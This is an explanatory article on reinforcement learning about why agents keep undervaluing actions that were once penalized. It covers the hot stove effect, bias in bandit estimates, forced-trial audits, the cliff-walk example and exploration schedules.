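# Persistent undervaluation of penalized actions in reinforcement-learning agents

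## Why a penalty can outlast its cause

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent receives a number after it acts and uses it to adjust its later behavior. Designers use negative numbers, or penalties, to discourage unwanted actions. An agent penalized for an action tends to take it less often or stop taking it.

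When an agent avoids a penalized action, it also stops collecting information about it. The penalty may have been bad luck, or the environment may have changed so that the action now earns a high reward. Either way, the agent has no new experience to correct its low estimate of the action, so the estimate can last long after the cause has gone. This persistent undervaluation can arise even when the agent's learning rule works as its designers intended.

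### Basic terms

A state is the situation in which the agent has to act, such as a chess position or a set of readings from a robot's sensors. In each state the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, usually a probability distribution over the available actions.

Many agents also keep a value estimate, or Q-value, for each action in each state, which estimates the total future reward from taking the action and then following the agent's policy. An action can have a low immediate reward but a high value, as when giving up a chess piece leads to a win. An action is undervalued when its value estimate is below its true value under the current environment and policy. A penalized action here is one that was followed by low or negative reward and that the agent now rarely or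 never takes, and many such actions have low estimates that are accurate.

The simplest way to learn a value estimate is to correct it a little after each reward:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the current estimate, r is the latest reward, and α is the step size, a number between 0 and 1. The difference r − Q is the error in the estimate, and the agent removes a fraction α of it. If α equals 1 divided by the number of times the agent has taken the action, Q is the average of the rewards so far. If α is constant, recent rewards count for more than old ones. In tasks with many steps, an estimate of the total future reward replaces r. In the basic form of the rule, the agent updates the estimate for the action it has taken and leaves the others unchanged.

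In on-policy learning, the agent learns only from actions chosen by the policy it is improving. Off-policy data come from a different policy, such as that of an older version of the agent, another agent or a person. An agent that can use such data may learn about actions its own policy avoids. Some agents learn offline, entirely from a fixed dataset, and their designers often deliberately lower value estimates where data are scarce.

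### Two actions and an outdated estimate

For example, an agent might have one state and two actions, A and B. Action A gave a reward of −1 when the agent first tried it and now gives +1. Action B always gives 0.5. The task ends after one action, so an action's value is its reward. The agent still estimates A's value at −1 and B's at 0.5. It therefore rates B 1.5 higher than A, although A is now better by 0.5, and it receives 0.5 less reward each time it chooses B.

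The estimate of −1 was correct when the agent formed it, and it would be easy to repair by retrying A. With α = 0.5, the first retrial would raise the estimate from −1 to 0, the second to 0.5 and the third to 0.75, which is above the estimate for B. But an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will never retry A.

Suppose instead that A gave a reward of +1 at first and now gives −1. The agent values A at +1, so it takes A again and receives −1. With α = 0.5, its estimate of A drops to 0, below that of B, and it switches to B after a single bad reward. The agent corrects an overestimate because it takes the action and sees the actual reward, but it avoids an action it underestimates and so misses the rewards that would correct the error. The correction of the overestimate is still incomplete, since the estimate of A remains at 0 when the true value is −1. This remaining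 error doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because B is the better action anyway.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) named this asymmetry the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain, who observed that a cat which has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a hot stove, or on a cold one (retold in Fujikawa, 2009, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*).

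Denrell and March showed that learning alone can make people and organizations averse to risk and resistant to change, tendencies that observers often attribute to character or culture. A learner that repeats its successes becomes biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones. The bias shrinks when adaptation is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered. In reinforcement learning, a small step size is one way to slow adaptation, because a single bad reward then changes the estimate only slightly. Denrell and March also noted that slower adaptation delays the learner in abandoning bad alternatives.

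The effect can occur even when a bad start only makes the learner sample an alternative less, rather than avoid it completely. Denrell (2024) calculated an example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. The learner first samples an alternative twice, with payoffs drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the average of the two payoffs is positive, the learner takes ten more samples, and if it is negative, only one more. It then averages all the payoffs. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of the final averages are negative, although the true mean is zero and the learner gives every observation equal weight.

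The general formula for the expected final average is:

E[x̄₂] = −[σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × exp(−c²k / 2σ²)

In this formula, the learner takes a first sample of size k, then a second sample of size h if the first average exceeds the cutoff c, or of size l if it doesn't. The standard deviation of the payoffs is σ. In the worked case k = 2, h = 10, l = 1 and c = 0, so the exponential factor equals 1. The bias disappears when h equals l and becomes positive if the learner samples more after bad results than after good ones.

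Noisier payoffs increase the undervaluation. With a standard deviation of 5, the expected average is −0.705. The share of negative averages should not change, because the cutoff is zero and multiplying every payoff by five changes no signs. Denrell reports 58.3% for this case, and the exact share is about 58.5% for both standard deviations. If l is zero, the learner drops the alternative altogether after a bad start, and the expected average is −0.235.

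The bias arises because the first two payoffs carry more weight after a bad start than after a good one. They are two of twelve observations after a good start, but two of three after a bad start. A first average of +1 therefore shrinks to an expected 1/6, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. With a standard deviation of 1, the first average is on average about 0.56 above zero after a good start and 0.56 below zero after a bad one. Learners with a good start therefore end at about +0.094 on average, and those with a bad start at about −0.376. Each group contains half the learners, so the overall mean is −0.141.

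Denrell proves that the result does not depend on the normal distribution or the two sample sizes. Suppose the payoffs have any distribution with mean u, the first sample contains k observations, and the second contains n. The expected final average then equals u plus k times the covariance between the first average and 1/(k + n). If n rises with the first average, 1/(k + n) falls, so the covariance is negative and the expected final average lies below u. If the payoff distribution is also symmetric with a single peak, more than half of all learners end with an average below u.

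Another of Denrell's theorems shows that the bias remains when a constant step size, which gives more weight to recent payoffs, replaces a plain average. The rule is z ← (1 − b)z + bx, which is the update for Q above in different notation. After n further samples, the old belief keeps a weight of (1 − b)ⁿ. With b = 0.1, that is 0.90 after one sample and 0.35 after ten. Low beliefs again fade more slowly than high ones because they lead to fewer samples.

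These theorems concern bad luck in an unchanging environment, whereas action A in the running example has actually changed. In both cases, the remedy is to sample the neglected action more. Denrell points out that the bias in a plain average eventually disappears as samples accumulate. This offers some reassurance about a learner that keeps sampling the action at a reduced rate, but none about an agent that has stopped sampling it.

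### Careful statistics and standard algorithms

A plain average ignores how few observations it contains. A Bayesian learner takes this into account. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the values an alternative might have, and moves away from it only as far as the amount of evidence justifies. Denrell shows that such learners are unbiased in one sense. If the true values are drawn from the prior, the average final belief across all learners equals the prior mean. This is because a rational belief has no predictable drift. If the learner could foresee that later evidence would lower its belief, it would have lowered the belief already.

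Most Bayesian learners nevertheless end below the prior mean when the payoffs and the prior are both normal and a higher belief leads to a larger second sample. Denrell simulated learners who took two samples and then either ten more or one more, as before, with a prior of mean zero and variance 1. The share of learners who finished below zero was 53.4% when the variance of the payoffs around their true mean was 1, and 57.7% when it was 5. Low beliefs rest on few samples and so stay fairly close to the prior, while high beliefs rest on many and can move further from it. A majority of slightly low beliefs and a minority of very high ones can therefore average out to the prior mean, and a particular agent can end with a low estimate even if its inference is sound.

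The same bias affects standard algorithms for bandit problems, the simplest tasks in reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among several actions with unknown average rewards. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the average observed reward of each action tends to lie below its true mean under any algorithm that meets two conditions:

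- If the algorithm would choose an action with a given average, it would also choose the action with a higher average, other things being equal.
- When the algorithm passes over an action, the rewards seen from that action have no influence on which of the others it takes.

With two actions, the first condition is enough. The result applies to the greedy algorithm, which always takes the action with the highest average, and to algorithms that explore. These include ε-greedy, which occasionally acts at random; upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which favor actions with few trials; and Thompson sampling, which chooses at random according to how likely each action is to be the best.

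A three-round example from the same paper shows how the bias arises. Two actions each give a reward of 0 or 1, with means μ₁ and μ₂. The algorithm tries each action once, then repeats the one that gave the higher reward, or action 1 if they tied. The bias in the average reward of action 1 is −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂, which is −0.0625 when both means are 0.5. Action 1 misses a second trial only when it gave 0 and action 2 gave 1, so its average stays at 0 with no second result to correct it.

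The theorem applies to an action and a time fixed in advance, so it does not mean that every value read from a trained agent is too low. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that averages are pushed up by stopping data collection when results look good and by selecting an action for study because its results look good. The net bias can be positive or negative. An auditor who looks only at the agent's favorite action may well find an overestimate, while the estimates of the avoided actions are too low.

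### Evidence from people

Experiments with people show a similar asymmetry, though its strength is in dispute. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) had 525 people each choose 100 times between a sure 250 points and a gamble for 500 points or nothing. People took the gamble in 35% of trials when its odds improved steadily, much as action A improved, and in 55% when its odds worsened at the same rate, although both gambles were worth the same over the whole task. They were slow to take up the improving gamble even when they saw the outcome of the option they had not chosen, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

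Feedback on avoided options does matter in other tasks. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (2021), Li, Gureckis and Hayes asked people to approach or avoid pictured bees, some of them harmful. Giving feedback on every bee, including those people avoided, roughly quadrupled the odds that they ended up with the correct rule instead of a cruder one that made them avoid harmless bees. Fujikawa gave 42 students feedback only on the option they chose. They took the riskier but better option 48% of the time, compared with 63% in earlier experiments where researchers had judged the hot stove effect weak.

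### Wrong estimates and wrong choices

An agent can underestimate an action's value and still make the right choice. The table shows variations of the running example in which B's reward stays at 0.5 and the agent takes whichever action has the higher estimate.

| A now pays | Agent's estimate of A | Undervaluation of A | Agent takes | Reward lost per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 2 | B | 0.5 |
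| +1 | +0.6 | 0.4 | A | 0 |
| +0.2 | −1 | 1.2 | B | 0 |

If the agent estimates A's reward at −1 when the true reward is +1, it makes the wrong choice. If its estimate is +0.6, it still undervalues A but takes it anyway, and will correct the error by doing so. If A's true reward is only 0.2, an estimate of −1 is badly wrong and nothing will correct it, but the agent loses nothing because B is better. Trying A again would even reduce its reward by 0.3. The size of the undervaluation is therefore a poor guide to how much reward the agent loses. An undervaluation of 0.6 would be enough to cause a wrong choice if A's true reward were +1, while one of 1.2 is harmless if the true reward is 0.2.

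Good learning normally produces some harmless errors. Nie and colleagues ran simulations with three actions whose true means were 2, 1.5 and 1. Under lil' UCB, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, the bias in the estimate for the best action soon went to zero, while the inferior actions could remain undervalued for a long time. Under the greedy algorithm, the bias for the best action leveled off below zero because in some runs the algorithm settled on an inferior action and did not return. An auditor should expect a well-trained agent to underestimate some inferior actions, but underestimating the best action is a real failure.

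Whether an error is harmless also depends on who uses the estimate. A company running a clinical trial that shifts patients toward the more promising treatments may care only about finding the best one. Other scientists may want to know how well each treatment works, so an estimate that is too low is a problem for them even if the trial identified the best treatment.

A change in the environment can also make a harmless error harmful. Suppose that A gives a reward of 0.2, the agent values it at −1, and the reward for B then falls from 0.5 to 0. Because the agent keeps choosing B, its estimate of B will fall to about 0. That is still above −1, so the agent stays with B and now receives 0.2 less on every choice than it would from A.

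## Checking whether a low value is wrong and worth correcting

A low value estimate may be accurate, and even a wrong one may do the agent no harm. To investigate, an auditor can first check how often and how recently the agent took the action. The auditor then makes the agent take the action again and compares the returns with the estimate, looks for the cause of any error, and calculates whether a correction would be worth making. This order works well in a simulator, where a bad trial wastes little more than computing time. If the trials have to take place in the live environment, the auditor should calculate whether a correction would be worth making before running them.

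### Records of past trials

The auditor needs to know how many times the agent has taken each action in each state and how long ago it last did so. It also helps to record the rewards and which version of the policy was running. In a task with many states, the agent may never visit the same state twice, so the auditor has to count over groups of similar states.

The number of trials behind an estimate helps show whether bad luck is a plausible explanation for a low value. Suppose the rewards for action A are normally distributed with a true mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single reward of −1 or less then has a probability of 2.3%, while an average of −1 or less over four trials has a probability of about 0.003%. Among 1,000 such actions, each tried once, about 23 would look this bad by chance, so bad luck could easily explain some low estimates based on a single trial.

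A high count is less reassuring if the agent uses a constant step size, because old rewards then fade from the estimate. After many updates with a step size of α, the estimate is about as noisy as a plain average of (2 − α)/α rewards, which is 19 if α is 0.1 but only three if α is 0.5. An agent with the larger step size could have taken an action 500 times and still undervalue it because of two or three unlucky results.

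The time since the last trial matters when the environment can change. If a penalty has a 0.1% chance of ending on any given day, the chance that it has ended passes 5% after about 51 days without a trial. An auditor who has rechecked many penalized actions can estimate this rate from the share that had improved.

### Forced trials

In a forced trial, the evaluator makes the agent take the action and records the return, which is the total reward from that point on. The agent then follows its own policy, because the value estimate refers to that policy. The evaluator should switch off learning during the trials so that the policy stays the same, and should use states that the agent actually meets. If the agent discounts later rewards, the evaluator must discount them the same way.

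If A always pays +1, one forced trial is enough to expose the estimate of −1 as wrong. Noisy returns require more trials. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Mean*, an online calculator, uses the standard formula for comparing an average with a fixed reference value. In slightly simpler notation it is:

n = [σ(z₁ + z₂) / Δ]²

Here n is the number of trials, σ is the standard deviation of the returns, and Δ is the difference that the auditor wants to detect. z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm, and z₂ depends on the desired chance of detecting a real difference, called the power of the test. For a one-sided false-alarm risk of 5% and a power of 80%, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842, so n is about 6.2σ²/Δ².

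Suppose A now yields +1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the auditor knows that B yields 0.5. The difference is 0.5, so the formula gives 24.7, which rounds up to 25 trials. The auditor concludes that A is better if the 25 returns average more than about 0.83. With only ten trials, the test would detect A's advantage just 47% of the time. Either halving the difference or doubling the standard deviation would raise the requirement to 99 trials.

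Showing that the estimate of −1 is wrong takes far fewer trials. The true mean differs from the estimate by 2, and the formula gives only two trials for a difference of that size. An auditor may therefore soon know that the agent undervalues A without knowing whether A is better than B.

If the auditor also has to measure B's value, using the same number of trials, the requirement doubles to about 50 trials of each action. But the agent takes B all the time, so its recent records usually provide a good estimate of B's value without extra trials.

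These numbers apply to a single trained agent. To learn whether a change in the training method prevents undervaluation in general, a designer needs to train several agents from different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), and σ becomes the spread between those agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, estimates that detecting an improvement of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per method and detecting one of 2 points takes about 100. These figures use a stricter two-sided test and the spread between the authors' own training runs. A thousand forced trials of one agent cannot replace the other agents, because they don't measure how much separately trained agents differ.

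The auditor should also decide in advance when to stop testing, because letting the results determine the number of trials biases the average, as in Denrell's examples.

### Causes of a low value

The simplest cause is bad luck. In that case, the agent has few records of the action, and the forced trials give clearly better returns under the same conditions. Learning from enough new trials solves the problem.

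When a penalty was real but has since ended, the record instead contains consistently low old rewards and consistently high new ones, as with action A. For example, a delivery robot might keep avoiding a corridor that builders once blocked, even after they have left. Correcting the value once is less satisfactory here, because an environment that has changed once may change again, so the agent needs to retry such actions from time to time.

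Generalization can lower the value of an action that the agent has never tried. Neural networks use many of the same parameters to estimate the values of different actions, so a penalty for one action also changes the estimates for others. Suppose an agent estimates A's value as u + a and the value of a third action, C, as u + c, with all three numbers starting at 0. The agent takes C repeatedly and receives −1 each time. The usual update changes u and c by equal amounts, so both end at −0.5. The estimate for C is then −1, which is correct, but the estimate for A has fallen to −0.5 even though the agent has never tried A.

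Retrying A would correct its value but introduce an error in C's. As A's estimate rises from −0.5 to +1, u rises to 0.25, which raises C's estimate from −1 to −0.25 even though C's reward is still −1. After correcting one action's value, the auditor should recheck the values of similar actions.

Designers also lower some values on purpose, as they often do in offline learning. If the algorithm subtracts 2/√n from each estimate, where n is the number of records of that action, then a single record of A with a reward of +1 gives A a value of −1. With 25 such records, A's value would be 0.6, which is above B's. The −1 is a cautious lower estimate rather than a best guess, and the auditor can recognize it from the training settings.

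A designer may also have penalized an action because it is harmful. In that case the low value is correct, and forcing the agent to try the action will produce the penalty again.

The remaining cause is a penalty that was right for the agent's policy at the time. Since then, the agent may have become more skillful, or its designers may have made its actions less random. A well-known test problem shows how much these changes can matter.

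### The cliff walk

*Cliff Walking*, a test environment in the Gym library, is adapted from a problem in a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. An agent has to cross a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns without falling off a cliff. The start is at the bottom left, the goal is at the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, but stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, so the best possible return is −13 (*QnRL*, 2026).

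Suppose the agent normally takes the action it rates highest, but with probability ε it picks one of the four directions at random. With ε = 0.1, its chance of stepping off the edge is 0.1/4, or 2.5%, on each square directly above the cliff. It crosses ten such squares, so it gets across safely with probability 0.975¹⁰, or 77.6%, and falls on about 22% of attempts.

The table shows how the edge route improves as ε decreases. The expected return accounts for the penalty for falling and for having to start again. It excludes random moves in other directions, which lengthen every route, and the risk of stepping into the cliff from the starting square, which every route shares.

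| ε | Chance of a fall per step | Chance of a fall per attempt | Expected return along the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 22% | −43.6 |
| 0.05 | 1.25% | 12% | −27.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.5% | 4.9% | −18.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 2.5% | −15.7 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | −13 |

A route along the top row takes 17 steps and carries almost no risk, so its return is about −17. The edge beats it only if ε is below about 0.015. An intermediate route, with one row between the agent and the edge, takes 15 steps, and the edge beats that route only if ε is below about 0.007. At ε = 0.1 the agent is right to give the edge a low value, but if its designers then set ε to zero and the agent keeps the old estimate, it undervalues the edge by about 30 points.

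Whether an agent makes this error depends partly on its learning rule. Two standard rules, Sarsa and Q-learning, update an action's value from the estimated value of what comes next. Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes, including random ones, while Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimate, even if the agent takes a different one. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, a Sarsa agent therefore learns to stay away from the cliff, while a Q-learning agent learns that the route along the edge is best but sometimes falls off during training.

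*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same contrast in a similar cliff world with ε = 0.3. The Q-learning agent tends to walk directly above the cliff, while the Sarsa agent keeps a safe distance. Among Q-learning agents with ε at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, those with higher ε did worse because they fell more often.

Sarsa's low value for the edge need not be permanent. According to the survey, Sarsa reaches the optimal values if its randomness falls to zero while it still tries every action infinitely often. If the randomness falls too quickly, the agent may stop visiting the edge before its estimates reflect its safer behavior.

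The cliff walk also shows how a forced trial can mislead. If the evaluator runs the trial with ε = 0.1 but the agent will later work with ε = 0, falls caused by random exploratory moves will seem to confirm the low value. The trial has to use the same policy that the agent will use when deployed.

The other problem arises when the evaluator forces only one step. Suppose a cautious agent with ε = 0 goes up one square from the start, and the evaluator then makes it step right, onto the edge. The agent then climbs to the top row, crosses, and comes down to the goal. This takes 17 steps, the same as its usual route, so the forced step looks no better. To discover that the edge can give a return of −13, the evaluator has to force the agent along the entire edge. When an action helps only if the right actions follow it, forcing that action alone measures its value under the agent's present policy,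 which can be lower than its value under a better policy.

### Whether a correction is worth its cost

An undervalued action is worth retrying if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. In the running example, each trial of A loses 1.5 compared with B if A's reward is still −1. If A's reward is now +1, switching to A gains 0.5 on every later choice. Suppose there is a 5% chance that A has improved. A test of 25 trials could lose 25 × 1.5 = 37.5. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for each remaining choice, so the test is worthwhile only if the agent has more than about 1,500 choices left.

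The general rule is that the number of remaining choices must exceed:

(number of trials × loss per trial) / (chance of improvement × gain per choice)

With a 50% chance that A has improved, 150 remaining choices would be enough. With a 1% chance, the agent would need 7,500.

The threshold of 1,500 is slightly too low, mainly because a test with 80% power misses one real improvement in five. It is about 1,750 after accounting for this and for the chance that the trials themselves earn more than B would.

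Testing in two stages greatly reduces the expected loss. The auditor could run three trials, stop if their average reward is zero or less, and otherwise continue to 25. If A's reward still averages −1, the test stops after three trials about 96% of the time, and the expected loss drops from 37.5 to about 5.9. If A's reward now averages +1, the chance of detecting the improvement falls only from 80% to about 78%. The test then makes up for its expected loss after about 260 further choices. The auditor can use this test to decide whether to switch to A, but should not use the average as the new value estimate, because the early stopping rule biases it.

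### Irreversible losses

The calculation so far assumes the agent can go back to B after a bad trial. A real robot that walks off a cliff doesn't return to the start, and a small risk of permanent damage can reverse the answer.

Suppose the agent has 2,000 choices left. In the simple calculation, the 25 trials have an expected gain of 50 and a possible loss of 37.5, so they seem worthwhile by 12.5. Now suppose that, if A has not improved, each trial also has a 0.1% chance of permanently disabling the agent. Over 25 trials, that amounts to a 2.5% risk of losing the 1,000 points the agent would have earned from B. Allowing for the 5% chance that A is now safe, this risk adds an expected loss of about 23.5, which turns the net gain of 12.5 into a net loss of about 11.

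A longer future doesn't necessarily make the test worthwhile, because the agent has more to lose as well as more to gain. With a 0.1% risk of permanent damage per trial, the test becomes worthwhile again once the agent has more than about 2,800 choices left. If the risk is above roughly 0.22% per trial, the expected loss grows faster than the expected gain, and the 25 trials aren't worthwhile however long the agent will run.

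The danger is greater still for an agent that never stops retrying. If each trial carries a 0.1% risk of permanent damage, the chance of such damage is 63% after 1,000 trials and over 99% after 5,000. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a general result about agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance from wherever they find themselves, in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If the environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, the agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, with probability 1. "Incapacitated" means that the agent no longer has any recognizable opportunity to bring about its own destruction, which for an advanced agent would imply a large loss of ability.

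Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption may have misled researchers designing safe exploration. Their theorem applies to agents with a very broad guarantee, so it does not rule out limited retrials. A designer who can exclude certain dangers, or accept that some actions will remain undervalued, can use less exploration. An agent can also learn about dangerous actions from a mentor instead of trying them itself.

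### Why an optimal learner may stop trying

Even without any risk of permanent damage, an agent that weighs costs and gains perfectly may give up the better action for good. This can happen when the agent discounts the future, so that a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it believes that A pays +1 with probability P and −1 otherwise, and that one trial would reveal which. If A pays +1, the agent gains 0.5 on this choice and every later one, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − γ). If A pays −1, the agent loses 1.5 once. Trying A is worthwhile if:

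P × 0.5/(1 − γ) > (1 − P) × 1.5

P has to exceed 23% when γ = 0.9, 2.9% when γ = 0.99, and 0.3% when γ = 0.999. An agent with γ = 0.9 that gives A a 20% chance of being better will not try it. It then learns nothing more about A, so its belief stays at 20% and it never tries A. If such beliefs are accurate on average, A is better in one case out of five. In those cases the agent undervalues A permanently, even though not trying it was the best decision given the agent's information and discount rate.

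An agent that starts out willing to try A can end up in the same position. Suppose that it uses γ = 0.9, assigns equal probability to A's average reward being +1 or −1, and correctly models the rewards as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Trying A is then optimal. If the first reward is below about −0.6, the probability that A is the better action drops below 23%, and another trial would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to settle the question. When A's true average is +1, the first reward is this low about 5.5% of the time, so at least that share of optimal learners will abandon the better action after a single trial, and others may do so later.

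The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a seller who experiments optimally with a limited set of prices may never learn which is the most profitable. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the result to a much broader class of problems. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, notes that the result depends on discounting. If rewards in an endless future all count equally, the gain from finding the better action eventually exceeds the reward lost in any fixed number of trials.

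Researchers also differ in how much importance they give to complete learning. Jacko describes one tradition, going back to the statistician Herbert Robbins, in which researchers put identifying the better option ahead of the reward lost in doing so. In two other traditions, they balance learning against earning reward, and the weight given to each depends on the length of the task or the discount factor.

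An auditor should base the calculation on the operator's time horizon rather than the agent's discount factor. Designers often choose γ to make training faster or more stable, even though later rewards matter just as much to them. With γ = 0.9, avoiding A may be optimal when P is 20%. But if the agent will make 10,000 more choices and its operator values them all equally, a single trial that reveals A's true reward is worthwhile whenever P is above about 0.03%.

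## How soon a value-based agent will try the action again

A value-based agent chooses actions by comparing their estimated values. If nobody forces it to retry action A, the time needed to correct its underestimate of A's value depends on how many retrials the correction takes and how often the agent's selection rule picks A.

A's estimate starts at −1 and its reward is now +1, so with a step size of α the estimate after n retrials is:

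Q = 1 − 2(1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 0.1, the agent's estimate of A's value is 0.49 after 13 retrials and 0.54 after 14. So it needs 14 retrials before it rates A above B, which always gives a reward of 0.5.

### Constant exploration

With two actions and ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent acts at random on 10% of its visits to the state, so it takes A on 5% of them. The first retrial comes after 20 visits on average. The fourteenth comes after 280 on average, with a standard deviation of about 73. Over those 280 visits, the agent takes B about 266 times and earns about 133 fewer points than if it had always taken A.

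The wait grows with the number of actions, because the agent divides its random choices among them. With ten actions, each has a 1% chance of being chosen at random per visit, so 14 retrials take about 1,400 visits. The wait grows much faster if the agent can reach A only through other actions that it also avoids. If two such actions come before A, and the agent takes each of the three with a probability of 5%, it tries A about once in 8,000 attempts, and 14 retrials take about 112,000 attempts.

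Exploration also reduces reward when the penalty is still in force. If A still yields −1, each retrial yields 1.5 less than the other action would, so an agent with ε = 0.1 loses an average of 0.075 per visit for as long as it runs. Designers often reduce ε over time to avoid this loss.

### Softmax selection

Softmax selection, also called Boltzmann exploration, makes the chance of an action depend on its estimate. With two actions, the chance of taking A is:

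P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(g/τ))

Here g is the estimated gap between B and A, which starts at 1.5, and τ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. The table gives average waiting times for the running example, again with α = 0.1.

| Temperature | Chance of a retrial at first | Visits until first retrial | Visits until 14th retrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 21 | 87 |
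| 0.2 | 0.055% | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.00003% | 3.3 million | 3.8 million |

At a temperature of 0.5, softmax starts with about the same chance of a retrial as ε-greedy selection with ε = 0.1, but it completes the needed retrials in less than a third of the time because each good result narrows the estimated gap and makes the next retrial more likely. At a temperature of 0.1, the first retrial raises the chance of another more than sevenfold. The wait for that first retrial makes up 86% of the total, so forcing a single trial would help the agent considerably.

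Softmax is also far more sensitive to the size of the penalty. If the agent had learned a value of −10 for A instead of −1, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 would still retry A after 20 visits on average, and would need 30 retrials, or about 600 visits, to prefer it. A softmax agent with a temperature of 0.5 would retry A about once in 1.3 billion visits. With very large penalties, a softmax agent will probably never retry the action, even at a temperature that explores well when penalties are small.

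### Exploration that decays

Many agents explore a lot at first and less as they learn. A common textbook schedule is ε = 1/t, where t is the number of visits so far. The chance of taking A on visit t is then 1/(2t), and the expected number of retrials in the first T visits is about:

½(ln T + 0.577)

T has to be about 8 × 10¹¹ for this to reach 14. An agent that visited the state 1,000 times a second would need about 26 years. By chance, some agents will need a thousand times more or fewer visits.

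The step size has an enormous effect under this schedule, because each additional retrial multiplies the waiting time by e², or about 7.4.

| Step size | Retrials needed | Visits at ε = 0.1 | Visits at ε = 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 60 | about 230 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 280 | about 8 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.01 | 138 | 2,760 | about 10¹²⁰ |

A small step size weakens the hot stove effect, but it also slows recovery once a low estimate has formed. If exploration also decays, a small step size can make recovery practically impossible.

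### The convergence condition

Even so, an agent with ε = 1/t satisfies the standard condition for learning the optimal values. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, called this condition GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". It has two parts:

- The agent takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
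- In the limit, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

Sarsa, the cautious learner in the cliff walk, then provably converges to the optimal values and an optimal policy. The proof assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, a separate table entry for each value, and rewards with finite variance. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of 1/n meets this requirement, but a constant one does not.

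Whether a schedule produces infinitely many retrials depends on the sum of the retrial probabilities. Let pᵢ be the chance that the agent takes A on its i-th visit, and suppose for now that the choices are independent. The chance of no retrial between visits m and n is:

(1 − pₘ)(1 − pₘ₊₁) … (1 − pₙ) ≤ e^−(pₘ + pₘ₊₁ + … + pₙ)

The inequality holds because 1 − x is never greater than e^−x. If the probabilities add up to infinity, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever the starting visit m. Another retrial is therefore certain after every visit, so there are infinitely many. If the probabilities have a finite sum, the remaining sum eventually falls below any positive number, such as 0.01. The chance of any further retrial is then below 1% and keeps falling, so the retrials eventually stop.

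In a learning agent the choices are not independent, because the result of one retrial changes the estimates and therefore the chance of the next retrial. Singh and colleagues handle this with an extended form of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory. The extended form replaces each pᵢ with the chance of a retrial given everything that has happened so far, and the conclusion stays the same.

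For ε-greedy selection they use ε = c/n, where n counts visits to the state and c lies between 0 and 1. With m actions, the agent takes each one with probability at least c/(mn) on the nth visit. The series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has an infinite sum, so the agent takes every action infinitely often even though ε falls to zero. The same argument covers ε = 1/t. But the sum grows only logarithmically, and with c = 0.5 the running example would take about 10²⁴ visits.

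The theorem describes only the limit, not how quickly the agent reaches it. It also assumes a fixed environment, whereas A's reward changed. With a decaying schedule, the wait depends heavily on how long the agent has been learning when the change occurs. The table shows how many more visits it takes for the expected number of retrials to reach 14.

| Schedule | Meets the condition | A improves at the start | A improves after 1 million visits |
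|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | No, never becomes greedy | 280 | 280 |
| ε = 1/√t | Yes | about 220 | about 28,000 |
| ε = 1/t | Yes | about 8 × 10¹¹ | about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| ε = 1/t² | No, too few retrials | never | never |

With ε = 1/t², the expected number of retrials is only 0.8, even if the agent runs forever. The schedules ε = 1/√t and ε = 1/t both meet the condition, but their waiting times differ by a factor of billions. Knowing that a schedule meets the condition is therefore of little use to an auditor, who should add up the retrial probabilities over the agent's actual running time.

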